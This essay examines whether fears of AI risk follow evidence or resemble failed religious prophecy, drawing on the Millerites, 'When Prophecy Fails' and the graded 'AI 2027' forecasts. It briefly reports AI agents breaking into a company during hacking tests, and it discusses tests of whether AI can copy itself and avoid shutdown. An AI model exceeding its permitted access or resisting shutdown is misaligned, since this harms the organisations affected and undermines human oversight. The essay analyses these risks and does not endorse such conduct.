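Some arguments for AI safety do make Pascal's mistake, most clearly those that demand a ban because nobody can prove that AI is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument from the 1970s, that governments should forbid research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, if there was even the smallest possibility of its creating an unstoppable germ. Scientists soon used the technique to make human insulin. Nobody could have proved that the technique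 was perfectly safe, just as nobody can prove that a malaria vaccine is. Brennan comes close to this mistake by saying that people should charge ahead only with technologies they know for certain will not cause extinction.

Arguments that depend on the number of future people are also suspect, and we can test them by leaving those people out. Suppose a charity says that a donation has a one in 100 trillion chance of preventing extinction. The donation saves 100 people in expectation if we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, but less than a ten-thousandth of a person if we count only the 8 billion people alive today. The case for donating then depends on multiplying a vast number by a probability that nobody could have measured. Future people may matter a great deal morally, but their number cannot make up for a lack of evidence that the donation does any good.

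An argument based on a probability of 1 per cent or more, and on people alive today, differs in form from Pascal's wager. It may still be wrong, because the 1 per cent may be far too high, but evidence can change its conclusion. The estimate needs to be more accurate for some policies than for others. A permanent ban on advanced AI might lead to millions of deaths if it delayed new medicines, so a government considering one would need to know whether the risk was nearer 1 per cent or one in a million. It would need far less precision to require laboratories to keep their agents contained during hacking tests. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company, and preventing another break-in would justify the requirement even if the chance of extinction were zero.

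## How to tell faith from belief that follows evidence

Someone who fears AI because her friends do may give the same estimate of the danger as someone who has read the experiments. A better way to tell them apart is to watch how they treat the belief over several years, especially after a prediction fails.

### Six signs

People whose beliefs follow evidence tend to show these signs:

1. *Other people can check where the belief comes from.* A reader can repeat an experiment or redo a calculation and find a mistake that the author missed. Nobody can repeat someone else's vision.
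2. *Forecasts come before the event.* Once people know what happened, they can make almost any vague statement fit it.
3. *Confidence moves in both directions.* News about a disputed question is usually mixed, so a person who follows it should sometimes become more worried and sometimes less.
4. *Believers record their errors.* Most people remember their successes better, and without a record nobody knows how far to trust their next forecast.
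5. *The group tolerates informed dissent.* If critics have to leave, the people who remain will agree with one another whether or not they are right.
6. *Opponents can agree on what would change their minds.* Events can then settle at least part of the argument.

The third sign is that a person grows more certain whatever happens, which means they are no longer treating the news as evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all of a programmer's work by the end of 2030. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that next year's progress will be slow, in which case she would lower her estimate to 20 per cent. If progress is fast, she must raise it to 70 per cent, because 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40. If both slow and fast progress would raise her estimate, it was too low to begin with. Someone can still honestly revise an estimate several times in one direction,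 for example if they started out badly wrong and found out gradually.

The second sign can be applied even to extinction, if the person who predicts it is paid in advance, since nobody could collect afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The stakes are small, but the date and terms are public.

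The six signs help an outsider decide how much to trust someone's word, and they make a mistaken believer more likely to discover the mistake. But a person can show all six and still be wrong, and a fanatic can be right by luck.

### What the Millerites did in 1843 and 1844

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from the Book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Like many Protestant interpreters, he took each day to mean a year. He counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about restoring Jerusalem, and arrived at about 1843. Tens of thousands of Americans believed him.

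In December 1842 Miller announced that Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. *Sketches of the Christian Life and Public Labors of William Miller* quotes his account of what happened when that year ended: "Our disappointment was great, and many walked no more with us." According to *William Miller Defends His Prediction* (2023), other followers searched the Bible for errors in his calculations. One of them, Samuel Snow, calculated a new date, 22 October 1844, which Miller eventually accepted. That day also passed without Christ's coming, and Adventists still call it the Great Disappointment.

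Some who stayed admitted a mistake. In *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (August 1845), Miller wrote that the public had a right to a "candid statement" about his disappointment. He accepted that he had the time wrong but still expected Christ soon. Others kept the date but changed their account of what had happened on it. They decided that the sanctuary was in heaven, and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work there on 22 October. This became a teaching of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

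Miller did better than his reputation suggests. He published his reasoning, named a period short enough for his readers to see it end, and admitted his error in print. Readers could check his arithmetic, but not his assumptions that a day in Daniel means a year and that the passage is about the end of the world. The arithmetic couldn't help him predict the future, because the numbers he started with had no connection to it.

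The heavenly reinterpretation was further removed from evidence than the original prophecy. People could see on 23 October that Christ had not returned to earth, but they had no way to observe a sanctuary in heaven.

### The group in "When Prophecy Fails"

A small group near Chicago is even better known than the Millerites, because psychologists were present when its prophecy failed. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, said beings from space had warned her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe, and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

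Festinger and his colleagues expected the failure to strengthen the group's faith. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done, and try to reduce it. A person who has given up her job for a prophecy may find it easier to win converts than to admit that she was wrong. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, this is what happened. The group had avoided publicity before the date. Early on 21 December, after the saucers had failed to come, Martin received a message that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the group began telephoning newspapers.

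In a 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. He retold the story of a faithful core that worked harder than ever to convince others. Critics of AI risk can use this story because it suggests that a missed date will only make believers more fervent.

### Thomas Kelly's challenge

Much of that story now looks false. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked the book's account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and old UFO magazines, and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, sent announcements to editors, and a magazine printed two of them. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenagers, who heard that only 144,000 people would be saved.

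The belief didn't last either. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she was saying that nobody could know the hour of such events. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings, and the original group broke up.

The researchers had also encouraged some of the behaviour that became the best evidence for their theory. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that all his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials.

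Kelly may have gone too far in the other direction. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for its article *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that the book was about the specific prophecy, and that general belief in UFOs was common in their circle anyway. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader thought Kelly overstated the difference between the book and the facts. The reader added that if Festinger clung to his theory against his own notes, he was behaving much as the theory predicts.

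### What is left of the theory

Cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group alone. In *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*, a reply to an article in The New Yorker, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point to a large number of other studies. They add that Festinger never claimed that failure always strengthens a belief or that the effect lasts for ever. He listed five conditions:

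- The person holds the belief deeply, and it affects how she acts.
- She has done something for it that is hard to undo.
- The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
- Events do refute it, and she recognises this.
- Other believers support her.

One of the theory's standard experiments has also been only partly replicated. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories repeated it with nearly 4,900 people. Most asked students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which students usually oppose. The theory predicts that students who were free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves they were made to do it. Students who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them than students who wrote about something neutral, but freedom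 to refuse made no difference. So people seem to adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, though perhaps not for the reason Festinger gave.

The claim about prophecy has held up less well. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common result of a failed prophecy is the death of the group, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find. Groups that take their dates from scripture are more likely to survive than those that rely on a leader's private revelations, which may help explain why the Millerites left a church behind and Martin did not. One exception is a sect studied by Balch and his colleagues, whose leader set twenty dates for Armageddon or smaller disasters between 1980 and 1995.

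Critics of AI risk therefore can't assume that people who fear AI will believe more strongly when a forecast fails. But if Kelly is right that Martin's followers gave up the flood prophecy within weeks or months, AI forecasters deserve little credit for giving up a failed date, since even a flying saucer group can do that. It is more revealing whether they re-examine the method that produced the date. Martin went on reporting messages from space, whereas an engineer whose bridge has fallen down is supposed to find out what was wrong with her calculations before she designs another.

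Festinger's second condition also explains why sacrifice is an ambiguous sign. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he is sincere. Laughead was also sincere, and he lost his job for promoting Martin's prophecy. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he told Riecken, "I've given up just about everything," and a little later, "I can't afford to doubt." Someone who has given up a lot for a belief is less likely to be lying about it, but may find it harder to abandon.

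### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded themselves

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before "AI 2027". In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that much of it reads like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. The blog is not a neutral source, since its owner, Scott Alexander, helped write "AI 2027".

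In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland checked what "AI 2027" had predicted for 2025. For each quantity, they compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If the scenario had a test score rising by 20 points in a year and it rose by 10, progress was at half the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software. The scenario had the best system scoring 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent.

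The forecasters could have given themselves a higher score. In the copy of the grading on LessWrong, they explain that their preferred methods, which group the predictions into categories, give between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84. Someone who wanted to defend the scenario would have chosen the 84, but the forecasters thought that scoring the predictions individually was a worse guide and put those results second.

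An AI Futures Project writer who worked on the scenario also offered an excuse in a comment. The writer said that the grade was "arguably" too harsh, because the scenario had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, before a METR study suggested that AI was slowing some programmers down. Prophets make excuses too, but this writer at least cited a study that anyone can read, and admitted one error to explain another.

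Forecasters may be too generous when they grade themselves. Ray Kurzweil marked his own predictions for 2009 and found 86 per cent correct or nearly so. When Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to mark them, the score was much lower. Outsiders have begun to grade newer forecasts too. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum covers Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. It leaves open his forecast that AI will do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. It does not count two other claims as successes, despite favourable headlines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that collected predictions in advance.

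### Honest updates or postponed prophecy

"AI 2027" describes a year in which AI takes over all the programming at a leading company and then improves itself into a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calculated that, at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had been 2028 when the scenario came out, so he seems to have moved later, though the two milestones aren't identical. The later update that Wennerberg summarises moved back towards 2027.

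A consistent forecaster has to move her date back a little when nothing happens, though to a critic this may look like Samuel Snow going back to the Book of Daniel. Suppose she thinks AI will automate coding in one of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, each equally likely. Her median date is the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without it, nine years are left, and the median moves back six months to the middle of 2032, even if she has learned nothing else.

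A predicted date that slips by a full year every year is more suspicious than one that slips by less, because it never gets any closer. This can be consistent if the forecaster thinks the chance is the same each year, as it is for the decay of a radioactive atom. It makes little sense if the forecast depends on a trend reaching a particular level, yet Armstrong and Sotala found this pattern among AI forecasters.

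The revisions to "AI 2027" look much more like updating on evidence than like postponed prophecy. Miller and his followers changed their date only after it had passed, and always to a later one, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland started moving theirs while 2027 was still in the future. They have moved it both earlier and later, in response to measurements that other people can look up. They also rebuilt the model behind the forecasts in December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's own list of posts.

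The forecast could still turn into a postponed prophecy. It is hard to hold anyone to a median that changes every few months, so the authors would do better to choose a few fixed questions, such as whether AI will do all the programming at a leading company by the end of 2028, and publish a probability for each every quarter. Someone outside the project should grade the results. If human programmers are still indispensable at the end of 2030, and the authors announce 2035 using the same method, critics can fairly accuse them of postponing a prophecy.

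### Two months of argument between sceptics and the worried

The sixth sign is the hardest to satisfy, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested it directly. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the concerned group as specialists and the sceptics as mainly superforecasters from the institute's 2022 tournament. Participants read each other's arguments and discussed them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31.

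At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics would become more worried if such a group found this, and the others would become less worried if none did. But the institute calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

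A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a good question can do little to narrow a disagreement. A worried person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 per cent would go up to 25 if the answer were yes and down to 15 if it were no. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent would go up to 1 or down to almost nothing. A yes would make both more worried and widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 24, while a no would narrow it to about 15. If the two answers are equally likely, the average gap afterwards is 19.5 points, hardly less than at the start, although both people have responded sensibly to the evidence.

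The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave a median 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this as one of the most thought-provoking results. The sceptics took the danger seriously, and much of the dispute was about whether it would arrive this century.

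The institute found little sign that the two groups had misunderstood each other. They seemed to disagree about more basic matters, such as how much weight to give a theoretical argument compared with the long record of technologies that did not end the world. Both sides wrote down dated questions and said how each answer would affect their views, which few churches would attempt, though a critic could fairly say that the disagreement resembles a dispute between churches. Anyone can check the analysis, because the institute published its code and the individual forecasts in *adversarial-collab*. The sample was tiny, though, and it left out people on both sides who would have refused to take part.

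### Sceptics' failed forecasts

Lists of failed predictions about AI usually contain the ones that came from believers. Sceptics have made plenty of their own.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered questions about this correctly. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessors. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his economics exams and bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of them before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam about two months later.

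The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on more than the Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave only a 9.7 per cent chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on a set of benchmarks, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

These sceptics were wrong about what AI would be able to do, but they could still be right that it will remain under control. However, many sceptics base their reassurance on AI staying limited for a long time, and their record on that question is poor. They responded to their errors in different ways. Caplan wrote that enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Marcus has offered large bets that AI won't be able to do specific tasks by a given year, so he can be shown to be wrong again. LeCun can argue that a chatbot gives the right answer without understanding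 tables, which may be true, but it isn't what most listeners thought he was predicting.

Enthusiasts can also check their predictions against what happened. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. By its own count, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half marks for the partly right ones. These forecasts came from people who follow AI for a living and looked only a year ahead, so confident forecasts about 2040 will probably be right less often.

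### Amodei's warning

Some people who think AI is dangerous have demanded higher standards from their own side. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of AI. He began by warning against "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He complained that some of the least sensible people in the debate had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language that recalled religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He wanted people to admit how uncertain they were and to prefer narrow rules that could be tightened if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

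Amodei's advice is good, but he has an interest in giving it. His company builds the systems that the people he criticises want to stop, so he benefits if the reasonable position is to carry on with care. Still, readers can hold him to what he wrote. He said that very powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away, though it could take much longer. His call for slower development after the summer's incidents is at least consistent with tightening the rules as the evidence becomes more worrying.

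### The signs applied

The table compares the Millerites with four groups in the AI debate. "Committed pessimists", such as Yudkowsky, think catastrophe is nearly certain on the present path. "Mainstream risk researchers" give it a much lower chance and spend their time testing systems or forecasts. "Confident dismissers" put the risk at about zero. "Accelerationists" want AI developed as fast as possible. The entries are judgments about how each group usually behaves in public, and every group has exceptions.

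| Sign | Millerites | Committed pessimists | Mainstream risk researchers | Confident dismissers | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can check the source | Partly. The sums were public, but their starting point was faith. | Partly. The arguments are public, but the last steps have no test. | Mostly. They publish data, though the final estimates are guesswork. | Partly. Some give technical reasons and others only mockery. | Partly. Progress is measurable, but the promised abundance isn't yet. |
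| Forecasts come first | Yes, with dates. | Sometimes. Many avoid dates. | Yes, often with probabilities. | Sometimes. Marcus and Caplan offered bets. | Often, but mostly about benefits. |
| Confidence moves both ways | No. It held until the date passed. | Rarely. Yudkowsky changed sides once, but good news has moved him little since. | Yes. | Rarely. | Rarely. |
| Errors go on record | Miller's did. Others reinterpreted theirs. | Sometimes. | Often. | Sometimes. Caplan admitted his surprise. | Sometimes. |
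| Dissent is tolerated | Partly. One leading preacher called churches that rejected the message "Babylon". | Mostly. They debate critics in public. | Yes. | Partly. Some call their opponents a cult. | Partly. Andreessen's manifesto puts "tech ethics" among the enemy's ideas. |
| Opponents agree on a test | Yes, until some moved the event to heaven. | Partly. They expect no clear test before it is too late. | Yes, though the tests settle little. | Partly. Few say what would worry them. | Rarely. |

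The researchers in the middle are best at following the evidence, but it is also easiest for them. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 per cent chance can revise that estimate after good or bad news without embarrassment, while someone who has publicly said that everyone will die, or that the whole idea is silly, has more to lose by changing their mind. Modest estimates can also be a way to avoid ever being clearly wrong.

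The first sign matters most, because public forecasts and honest records help only if the belief comes from something connected with its subject. Miller did well on the second and sixth signs, better than many people who write about AI today, but Christ did not return in 1844 as he had predicted. AI forecasters do rely on experiments and trends connected with AI, though they may be misreading them badly.

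A person's group is only a rough guide to whether their beliefs follow evidence. LeCun and Marcus are both famous sceptics of today's AI, but Marcus has named tasks and dates against which his doubts can be tested, which is a reason to listen to him a little more closely. Likewise, if a worried researcher can say what last made her less worried, and by roughly how much, her fear probably follows evidence.
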